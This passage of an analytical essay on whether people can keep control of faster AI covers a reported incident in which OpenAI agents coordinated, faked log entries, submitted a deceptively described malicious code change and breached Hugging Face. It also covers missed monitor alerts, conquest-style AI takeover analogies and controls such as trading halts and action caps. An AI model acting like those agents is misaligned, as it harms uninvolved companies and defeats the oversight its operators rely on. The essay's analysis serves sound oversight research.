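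The events of Sunday 19 July support this view more strongly, because by then people had been warned. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. That is not unreasonable for a weekend investigation that starts with one odd signal, but it was too long to prevent agents from reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and taking control of a machine in one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

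Yet OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to act, for reasons that had little to do with speed. In late May, six weeks before the main board appeared, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board in the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared system, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to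 act on.

The alert of 27 June is the hardest to blame on speed or a lack of monitoring. People were looking, found the right agents, and had the power to stop them. But they misjudged what they saw, as people often do with a kind of failure that is new to them.

OpenAI also had a tool that could have raised the alarm during the attack, but had not switched it on for these tests. The tool uses AI to read the reasoning that models write down as they work and to flag signs of misconduct. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company makes this claim in hindsight, after using this incident to improve its monitors, but it is believable because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about attacking a company that had nothing to do with their task.

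Hugging Face had warnings too. According to noze, several of the company's security tools detected signs of the attack while it was happening, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them in time.

The breach therefore looks more like a failure to watch and act than a case of agents too fast for anyone to stop. A day's warning is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its staff to show that a severe alert is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. Even on the busiest day, the agents took 11 and a half hours to go from reading data on a Hugging Face server to running commands on it. A person who checked a summary of the agents' activity twice a day might have caught them in time.

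But that person would have depended on a machine to write the summary, because nobody could have read the reasoning of tens of thousands of agents. Half an hour is also a long time during an attack, since agents working at the pace of 11 July would take about 160 actions. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

A large part of the attack stopped before anyone at either company is known to have intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents shut down at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR does not know why the agents shut down, but it suspects that some outside process ended them.

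### Finding out what had happened

Understanding the attack took far longer than carrying it out, even with AI to help. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Such safeguards can delay organisations that need AI to follow a fast attack.

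METR's investigation was larger. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, and by the end OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. It would take about 1.3 million people, each reading five tokens a second, to match that rate.

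METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the agents under study had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch any of its agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

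The investigators also could not rely completely on the records, because agents had faked entries in at least 96 of them. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but better fakes would have been harder to spot.

The agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Many of the records were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only two million, one person would need about 70 years to read them full-time at an ordinary pace.

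## What do plants, apes and other biological comparisons show?

Writers on AI often look to biology for evidence about what happens to the slower side, because fast and slow species have lived together for far longer than people and computers have. But "faster" can mean reacting, breeding or evolving faster, and these don't always go together. People can react within a quarter of a second, for example, but take about 20 years to grow up.

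### Plants and the animals that eat them

Critch compares people to plants to suggest that a much faster civilisation might treat us as scenery or raw material. Plants respond to events, but far too slowly to stop a cow or a chainsaw. Yet they are still abundant, which suggests that slowness alone does not lead to displacement.

Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of living things contains. Of a total of about 550 billion tonnes, plants account for about 450 billion, all animals together for about 2 billion, and humans for 0.06 billion. Plants therefore contain about 7,500 times as much carbon as humans. The animal figure could be wrong by a factor of five, but the plant figure is much more certain.

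People have still done plants a great deal of harm, roughly halving their total mass since civilisation began. But wild mammals have fallen to about a sixth of their former mass, even though they react about as quickly as we do, so fast reactions did not protect them.

In the oceans, slower-growing organisms eat faster-growing ones. About 1 billion tonnes of algae and other producers, which can replace themselves within days, feed about 5 billion tonnes of consumers, some of which take years to replace themselves.

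Plants survive partly because animals would starve without them. A machine that ran on sunlight or nuclear power could do without people, so the large mass of plants should not reassure us much unless machines will need people in a similar way.

Mass also measures survival rather than control. A wheat field may flourish for centuries, but only as long as farmers want wheat. Plants never had control over events to lose, so the comparison is relevant to whether people would survive among faster machines but is little help in judging whether they would keep control.

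### How finely animals divide time

A lamp that flashes ten times a second visibly flickers, but one that flashes fast enough looks steady. The rate at which the flicker disappears is called the critical flicker fusion frequency. To measure it in an animal, researchers can train the animal to choose between flickering and steady lights, or record the electrical response of its retina. An animal with a higher frequency can see changes that are too quick for animals with a lower one.

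Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013) compared 34 vertebrate species in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*. The table shows some of their figures.

| Animal | Flicker fusion (flashes per second) | Multiple of the human figure |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 55 | 0.9 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.5 |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 | 1.6 |
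| Pigeon | 100 | 1.7 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |

Vision was fastest in small animals that use a lot of energy for their weight and live in bright light. In the study's statistical model, an extra 10 kg of body mass lowers the figure by 2 flashes a second, and living in dim light lowers it by 41. Healy and colleagues' explanation is that fast vision takes energy, which a large animal would waste because its body cannot turn quickly enough to use the information.

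A larger study, of 237 species, found a similar link with how animals live. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals “see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) reports that flying animals had vision about twice as fast as those that don't fly. Animals that chase fast prey also had faster vision than those whose food hardly moves. The measurements are rough, however. *Temporal vision* notes that many studies do not properly record light level or temperature, both of which affect the result.

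An animal can also move too fast for its own senses. Healy and colleagues describe a tiger beetle that runs too fast for its eyes to follow its prey, so it has to keep stopping as it hunts. In control theory terms, the beetle pauses the process until its feedback catches up.

These differences are tiny beside the speed-up factors of 10,000 or even ten million that some writers claim for AI. The ground squirrel's figure is less than nine times the eel's, which is closer to the "several" times measured for AI agents on whole tasks. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* gives a much wider range among animals, from 0.57 flashes a second for a snail to between 300 and 500 for a beetle, although the researchers who measured the beetle acknowledged that their figure was inaccurate. The beetle's figure is roughly 500 to 900 times the snail's, which is still well short of 10,000.

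Within this range, faster perception has not given animals power over those that perceive more slowly. Chickens and macaques can see flicker that people cannot, yet people keep both in captivity. However, flicker fusion measures how fast an animal sees, not how fast it thinks or decides.

### Apes and human beings

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarise a comparison made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fate of gorillas now depends on humans, whose ancestors separated from theirs about ten million years ago, and our own fate could come to depend on superintelligent machines in the same way. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", and other writers call it the "second species argument".

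Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the comparison with apes "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so greater intelligence isn't always enough to gain control. Human intelligence may not fully explain human power. A person with no education and no help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, because people depend on knowledge and tools that others have passed on. Carlsmith's most important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how AI systems develop.

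Russell's comparison doesn't involve reaction speed. But if culture explains much of human power, speed could still matter by letting machines build up shared knowledge faster than people do. Machines might also cooperate in much larger groups. Hendrycks notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that a person can maintain only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system might maintain millions.

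### Large mammals and light hunting

People have contributed to the extinction of many large animals, and the slowest breeders may have been the most vulnerable. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11, including three species of elephant and four of rhinoceros, survived until the year 1000. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* cites Johnson's finding that large, slow-breeding mammals were more likely to die out in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

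*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* notes that animals that had never met humans before may have died out even when people hunted them very little. Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by at most 2 per cent a year, and hunters kill 2.5 per cent a year. The herd then shrinks by half a per cent a year, or about 12 per cent in a 25-year human generation. Hunters without written records could easily mistake that decline for a run of bad years, but after 1,000 years only 67 animals would be left. A species that can grow by 20 per cent a year could easily replace a 2.5 per cent loss.

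In this example, the animals die out because they breed too slowly to replace those killed, even if they run as fast as any other prey. The hunters don't have to be quick. People could lose influence over events in a similar way, through a series of changes that each seem too small to be worth resisting. This gradual disempowerment would be unlike Wiener's example of a car hitting a wall.

Researchers disagree about how much people contributed to the extinction. In the 1960s, Paul Martin proposed the "overkill" hypothesis, that hunters caused the loss of most of North America's large mammals. But *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* found that these declines followed changes in climate rather than growth in the human population. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel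 (2018) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how the populations of humans and large mammals changed. They linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change.

The evidence that people caused the extinctions is stronger in Australia. *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* dates the start of the extinctions in the south-west to about 45,000 years ago, some 2,000 years after people had spread across the continent. In South America, according to *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, people may have lived alongside large animals for about 2,500 years before the animals declined. The decline began when hunters adopted a new kind of stone point. Yet direct evidence of hunting is rare, and the species people probably hunted most, the guanaco (a relative of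 the llama), survived.

Slow breeding doesn't explain everything either. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* found no sign that heavier or slower-breeding species disappeared earlier than others in Sahul, the continent that Australia and New Guinea formed when sea levels were lower. Slow breeders may still have been more likely to die out eventually.

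### Microbes and the immune system

Disease is the best biological evidence that a slow species can survive attack by a much faster one. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could go through more than 650,000 generations in one 25-year human generation. If people could adapt to new germs only by having children with better genes, the germs would always be far ahead.

The body solves this problem with cells that evolve quickly inside it. A person has an enormous variety of white blood cells called B cells, each with a slightly different receptor. When a germ arrives, the few B cells whose receptors fit it start to multiply. Their descendants mutate, and those that grip the germ best multiply most, so within a week or two the body makes large numbers of well-fitting antibodies. Some of these B cells remain for years, which makes the next response much faster. The person doesn't have to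 understand the germ, or even know it is there. This is the closest biological parallel to using fast AI systems to guard against other fast AI systems.

The defence fails in several ways, and some of them would matter for AI as well:

- It may be too slow. Some infections kill people before enough antibodies are ready. A vaccine helps by preparing the response in advance.
- The target may keep changing. Influenza viruses change so often that manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly.
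- The attacker may disable the defence. HIV infects the cells that coordinate the immune response.
- The defence may attack the wrong target. In autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, it damages the body's own tissue.

Immune cells also die if the body dies, so evolution favours cells that protect it. An AI system used to monitor other AI systems might not depend in this way on the people it protects.

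In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that even AI systems reproducing in the wild would probably not end human civilisation. He compares them to disease-causing parasites, which rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects a long arms race instead, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome.

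Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, partly because many of them would die out too. The chytrid fungus, which scientists blame for the loss of dozens of amphibian species, is less limited by this because it infects many kinds of frog and can survive after one disappears. AI systems that could run without people would be even less limited. Boudry accepts that humans are an exception to his rule, because they helped drive large mammals to extinction. He replies that those animals had no help against a uniquely intelligent species, while people would have obedient AI systems on their side.

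A germ can also do great harm without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. The paper adds that when control over something that evolves is imperfect, it tends to favour the variants that escape it, which is how bacteria became resistant to antibiotics.

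### Do machines evolve?

The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines were evolving too. He was struck by how fast they had advanced compared with animals and plants. He expected that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich).

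Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, gives the modern version of the argument. He relies on three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Individuals differ. AI systems have different goals and abilities, for example.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers copy, adjust and imitate existing systems.
3. Some kinds spread more than others. Customers buy the systems that work best.

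None of the conditions requires genes, so Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI. He thinks it will favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For instance, one company might tell its AI system never to break the law, while a rival tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options, so it may earn more and win more customers. A system that is hard to switch off is also more likely to stay in use.

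Speed is central to this argument because natural selection depends on the number of generations. Hendrycks suggests that several generations of AI could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. That would require machines to redesign themselves with no one checking each version. A company releasing a new model every two months would produce only 420 in 70 years.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do as well. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce, which is the opposite of the selfishness Hendrycks expects. AI developers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from each other, which makes the process even less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think that who controls reproduction matters most. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would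 be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose work the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes, think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but developers are selecting AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. His example is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while developers want agents that can get round unexpected obstacles.

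In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. This ability could let natural selection begin, even though natural selection did not produce it.

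The attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. OpenAI chose which models to train and use, so its agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Generations of blind selection therefore cannot explain the agents' behaviour, but domestication did not prevent it.

### Who makes whom, and who needs whom?

The biggest difference between AI and all these comparisons is that people design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths and gorillas had no part in designing or training humans. People choose what AI systems learn from, test them before release and own the computers they run on. This gives people many chances to prevent trouble before a fast system starts work. Owners may get little benefit from these chances if they never look at the system's behaviour or if they fear that a rival will overtake them.

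How much people and AI will depend on each other is also harder to predict than in the comparison with plants. Today's AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, so a system that harmed people on a large scale would soon put itself at risk. Robots could remove that protection by doing this work instead, as they do in *AI 2027*. People who rely on AI to run hospitals or power grids may also find it harder to switch off.

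People and machines might also come to depend on each other so closely that neither could survive without the other. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". They compare this to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells, but present the idea as speculative. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that natural selection would have to act on the human and the AI as a single unit, and that a change in how information is stored and passed on would not be enough.

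The merger of microbes also shows that something can be needed without being in control. One of the two microbes became the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, and complex cells can rarely do without them. But most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live or reproduce independently.

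## What do conquest, war and the replacement of horses show?

In most of the biological comparisons, the losing side could not plan, bargain or learn from its mistakes. The defeated people could do all three when Spain conquered Mexico and when Germany defeated France in 1940, so these cases may be better evidence of what speed does to a society. Economists have also compared workers to the horses that engines replaced.

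### Small groups that took over large societies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used sixteenth-century conquests as evidence about AI in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought that taking over the world would require more power than everyone else combined. He called that view simplistic in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

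Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. In 1520 he defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, soon afterwards, but he captured it the next year. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful, then gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, captured the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean in seven years, although some of his enemies had more guns.

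Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and good training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with modest advantages, even if it started with a tiny share of the world's resources and little knowledge of the world. It could advise one human faction until it became the real ruler. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the conquistadors as people who turned small advantages into dominance.

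Historians object first to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards beat an empire. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls the question of how so few Spaniards won misleading. At the final siege Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at most one attacker in 80 was Spanish. Many of the allies were old enemies of the Aztecs with their own aims. According to Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall regards the conquest as in many respects a civil war. The allies' role changes Kokotajlo's lesson more than it refutes it, since his AI advisers would also rely on divisions among people.

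The second objection concerns disease. A college textbook from Macmillan calls European viruses "even more powerful weapons" than cannon and muskets. In Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons had fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that in Mexico smallpox came only after Cortés had entered the capital, and that it killed his allies too. It played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo briefly added a warning that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

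He also argued that a society that lost nine people in ten to disease would keep about a tenth of its strength, still far more than the Spaniards had. A critic answered that it would also lose its commanders and its ability to organise. That seems right, and it makes Peru a poor guide to how a healthy society would fare. The critic added that European powers could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Afonso's case avoids the problem of disease, but he captured ports without conquering the empires behind them.

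### Were the conquerors quicker?

The Aztecs were faster than the Spanish in some ways. Townsend (2003) notes in *Burying the White Gods* that they could shoot six arrows in the time a Spaniard took to fire once, though Spanish armour stopped most of them. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, had kept lookouts on the coast since 1517, and messengers reported to him constantly as Cortés marched inland. But nobody could tell him who the strangers were or how many more might follow. Europeans, by contrast, had printed books about the Americas, and the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec art in Brussels a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

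The best example of a quick strike is Pizarro's ambush, which captured the Inca emperor before his army could respond. A broken promise contributed as much as speed to its success. Cortés claimed to have seized Moctezuma within a week of reaching the Aztec capital. Townsend thinks Cortés actually arrested him about five months later and changed the story to give the Spanish king a legal claim to Mexico.

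Speed mattered more over the war as a whole. The Aztecs made extra-long spears to use against Spanish horsemen, and their canoeists learned to zigzag so gunners could not aim at them. In Peru, Dyck reports, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Both peoples learned quickly, but nobody could build a steel industry or an ocean-going fleet in the two years that the Aztecs had. Japan faced far better Western weapons in the 1850s and stayed independent, partly because it had decades to modernise. People may likewise be able to adapt to a powerful new AI system if they have enough time before the decisive events.

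### Boyd's decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, built a theory of war around speed of decision. The Air Force's university press published his briefing slides two decades after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). He divided fighting into a repeating cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, usually called the OODA loop. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and moves the controls, then looks again.

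Boyd argued that the side with the faster cycle can get "inside" its opponent's. *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) reproduces his slogan: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Suppose an attacking column changes direction every 12 hours and the defenders need 48 hours to find it and move their guns. By the time the guns are in place, the column has changed direction four times. The defenders' response made sense for a situation that no longer exists, and it may have made things worse by taking the guns from where they were needed. Boyd expected repeated failures of this kind to cause confusion and then panic, until the slower side stopped functioning as an army.

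### France in 1940

The German campaign of May and June 1940 was one of Boyd's main examples. German tanks came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May and reached the English Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

There is good evidence that the French command was slow. The historian Marc Bloch, who served as an officer in the campaign, wrote that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat" (quoted in *Strange defeat*, 2022). In his history of the campaign, reviewed in HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser found that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The Germans had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French. When General Weygand took over the French army,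 his new headquarters had one telephone, whose operator took lunch from noon until two.

France was slow partly by choice. Its generals planned for carefully controlled battles that they could run by field telephone and courier, as in the First World War. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* reports that the army spent 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

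If "minutes" means half an hour and the French took two and a half days, German orders took effect 120 times faster. That is more than the speed-up factor of 100 discussed earlier for AI, but it applies only to orders, not to the movement of tanks. Even so, historians think the French could have won. Frieser considers the German plan a reckless gamble that a decent Allied performance should have stopped. The New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg* describes several occasions when the French could have halted the advance if they had kept their tanks together.

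The Allies were also in the wrong place. University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'* explains that they expected the main attack in the Low Countries and sent their forces into Belgium to meet it. HistoryNet's reviewer calls this advance brilliant, but for the wrong side. Deciding faster would not have helped the Allies while they misunderstood the German plan, and advancing quickly in the wrong direction made the trap worse.

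Most of the German army was slow as well. According to Bookmate's description of Clark's book, 90 per cent of German ground forces depended on horses, bicycles or walking. A small, fast part of the army was enough because it struck where the Allies were weak and broke the links between them.

The same methods later failed. Boyd's list of fast armoured campaigns has 12 successes and five failures, including Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. He noted that an attacker struggles to maintain a fast tempo when it has to keep shifting its forces. The Soviet Union had room to retreat and reserves to bring up, so it could survive being slow in 1941 and improve later. The successful guerrilla campaigns Boyd listed include China's, which took 22 years. He thought guerrillas also acted faster than their opponents, but they could hardly have won without popular support and the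 ability to last.

INFORMS (2010), the society for operations research, says that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", although Boyd hated oversimplification. The British officer Jim Storr rejects the loop itself. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, which would make its cycle 36 hours long. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster because they looked again while they were still acting. Storr's point also applies to people overseeing AI, who can prepare responses in advance.

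### Workers and horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) expected people's role in production to shrink as the role of horses had shrunk before tractors replaced them entirely. Earlier machines had taken over the work of muscles, which left people free to do mental work. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system.

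Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to criticise the usual measure of productivity, which divides output by the number of workers. If a farm goes from ten horses to one and still grows the same harvest, the harvest per horse rises tenfold, even if the farmer is about to sell the last horse. High productivity therefore doesn't show that workers are safe from being replaced.

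The United States had roughly 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 26 million at the peak around 1915. For decades, machines increased the demand for them, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses had to haul them from there. That growth did not protect the animals once lorries and tractors could do the remaining work of hauling and ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

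The decline took 45 years, an average of just under 5 per cent a year. If workers spread evenly over 40-year careers faced the same decline, retirement alone would account for about half of it. At ten times that pace, half the jobs would disappear in about a year and a half, and very few workers would be close enough to retirement to leave in that time. The speed of the change would matter a great deal to those workers, even though tractors didn't replace horses by reacting faster.

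Economists answer that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and change their work. A horse that owned the farm could have lived comfortably off the tractor. Horses could not vote for a tax on tractors or train as mechanics. These are real differences, and each of them has a limit:

- Owning capital protects only people who own enough of it. Savings of £50,000 that earn 5 per cent a year bring in £2,500, which nobody can live on in a rich country.
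- Voting works while governments have to obey voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could weaken once states no longer depend on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. A law may also come too late if it takes three years to pass and the jobs go in one.
- Changing work helps only if some work remains that people do better or more cheaply. If retraining takes two years and machines learn the new job in one, people arrive after the machines.

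The answer is strongest for people who own property in a working democracy when change is slow. It fails for people who depend on wages if machines can do almost everything and the change comes faster than workers can retrain or legislatures can pass laws.

### What historical comparisons leave open

Writers remember Cortés and the fall of France because the outcomes were dramatic, but to find out how often the faster or better-equipped side wins, they would also have to count its defeats. Kokotajlo can partly answer this objection. His conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he could not have picked them from a long list of failures. Before he had heard of Afonso, he had also predicted that he would find a third case.

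But some expeditions failed. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, lost much of his force in the snow of the Andes on the way to the northern Inca empire in 1534–35, and then found that other Spaniards had got there first. The New York Review of Books describes how Paquiquineo, a Native American whom the Spaniards had converted, led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans in a mission on the east coast of North America. Philip II of Spain then cancelled further exploration there.

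The winners also had several advantages at once, so their success can't show how much speed contributed.

| Case | How long it took | Where speed helped | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Two years | Horsemen's raids, and too little time for the Aztecs to copy Spanish technology | Steel, ships, local allies, smallpox |
| Peru | 40 years, after one sudden ambush | Seizing the emperor | Steel, horses, smallpox, civil war |
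| France | Six weeks | Orders acted on in minutes | Surprise, radios, Allied forces in the wrong place |
| American horses | 45 years | Very little | Cheaper machines, and owners who decided which horses to keep |

As with the mammoths, none of the losers had built its rival. AI companies control how their systems are trained and tested, so these comparisons are too pessimistic if the companies use that control well. But a rival that people have built and trusted may already have access to their systems, whereas Cortés had to talk his way into Tenochtitlan.

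### Slow parties that kept control

During the conquests, slow rulers also sometimes controlled fast agents. In 1515 the king of Portugal replaced Afonso as governor, although a letter took about six months to reach India. Kokotajlo treats Afonso's loss of favour as a sign of how divided the conquerors were, but it also shows that a distant court could keep control of its governor. In the 1540s Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled and took control of Peru. The Spanish king sent an official, Pedro de la Gasca, with very few soldiers but the power to pardon rebels. Most of Gonzalo's army deserted to Gasca before the final battle in 1548, and Gonzalo died the next day.

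Company owners may meet once a year while their managers make decisions every day. The owners usually keep control because auditors check the accounts, and because banks and courts recognise the owners' right to dismiss managers, so a dismissed manager who refused to leave would soon be unable to sign for the company.

Legislatures act much more slowly than armies, but some have kept control of them. Since 1689, English law has forbidden a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. An army could still seize a parliament in an afternoon, and many have. Where armies have obeyed, soldiers have needed pay approved by the legislature, and a general planning a coup has had to worry that his own officers would refuse to join.

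In all these cases the faster party needed something that the slower one could withhold, such as money or legal authority. It was also made up of people, who could change sides. AI agents need electricity and chips, which gives the owners of those resources some of the same power, but they do not need wages or a pardon. Copies of one model may also be less likely than soldiers to desert one by one. Before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents had spent hours on the message board, and the great majority of them joined the attack.

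## What could keep people in control of faster machines?

People can control a faster agent by withholding what it needs, as kings and parliaments did, but only if they realise in time that they should. To make up for the shortage of time, people could slow the machine down, set limits before it starts, have equally fast AI check its work, or speed up their own responses.

### Slowing markets down

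US regulators responded to the Flash Crash within weeks. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 company whose share price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Under a stricter rule introduced in 2013, exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's recent average price, usually 5 per cent for the largest companies, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. A five-minute pause is 60 times as long as the five-second pause during the crash, and it gives traders time to look for news and decide what a share is worth.

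Halts hurt anyone who needs to sell at once, and they can spread confusion. On 24 August 2015 the new rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses in one day. With so many shares and funds paused, traders struggled to value the rest. A halt can also encourage the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who expected a halt had reason to sell before it came, and the markets closed early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then dropped the rule.

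The American exchange IEX slows trading all the time by sending orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Some orders on IEX automatically follow the price on other exchanges. Without the delay, a very fast trader could see a price change elsewhere and trade at the old price before IEX updated it. The delay protects slow traders from fast ones, but it doesn't give anyone time to step in, because a person takes about 700 times as long to react.

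The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change in 2015. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, so whoever arrives first wins, however small the lead. Under their proposal, exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is a millisecond faster would benefit only from news that arrives in the last millisecond of each interval, or 1 per cent of the time. Budish, Cramton and Shim also studied brief price gaps between the E-Mini and a fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, so traders had to be faster to exploit it, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

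### Caps and waiting periods for AI

An employer can slow AI agents by capping how much they do. If reviewers can check 100 actions an hour and each agent takes 12, the employer can run eight agents. The cap has to apply to actions as well as agents, because eight agents that became ten times faster would take 960 actions an hour. With a cap, the employer gives up all the work that the agents could otherwise have done.

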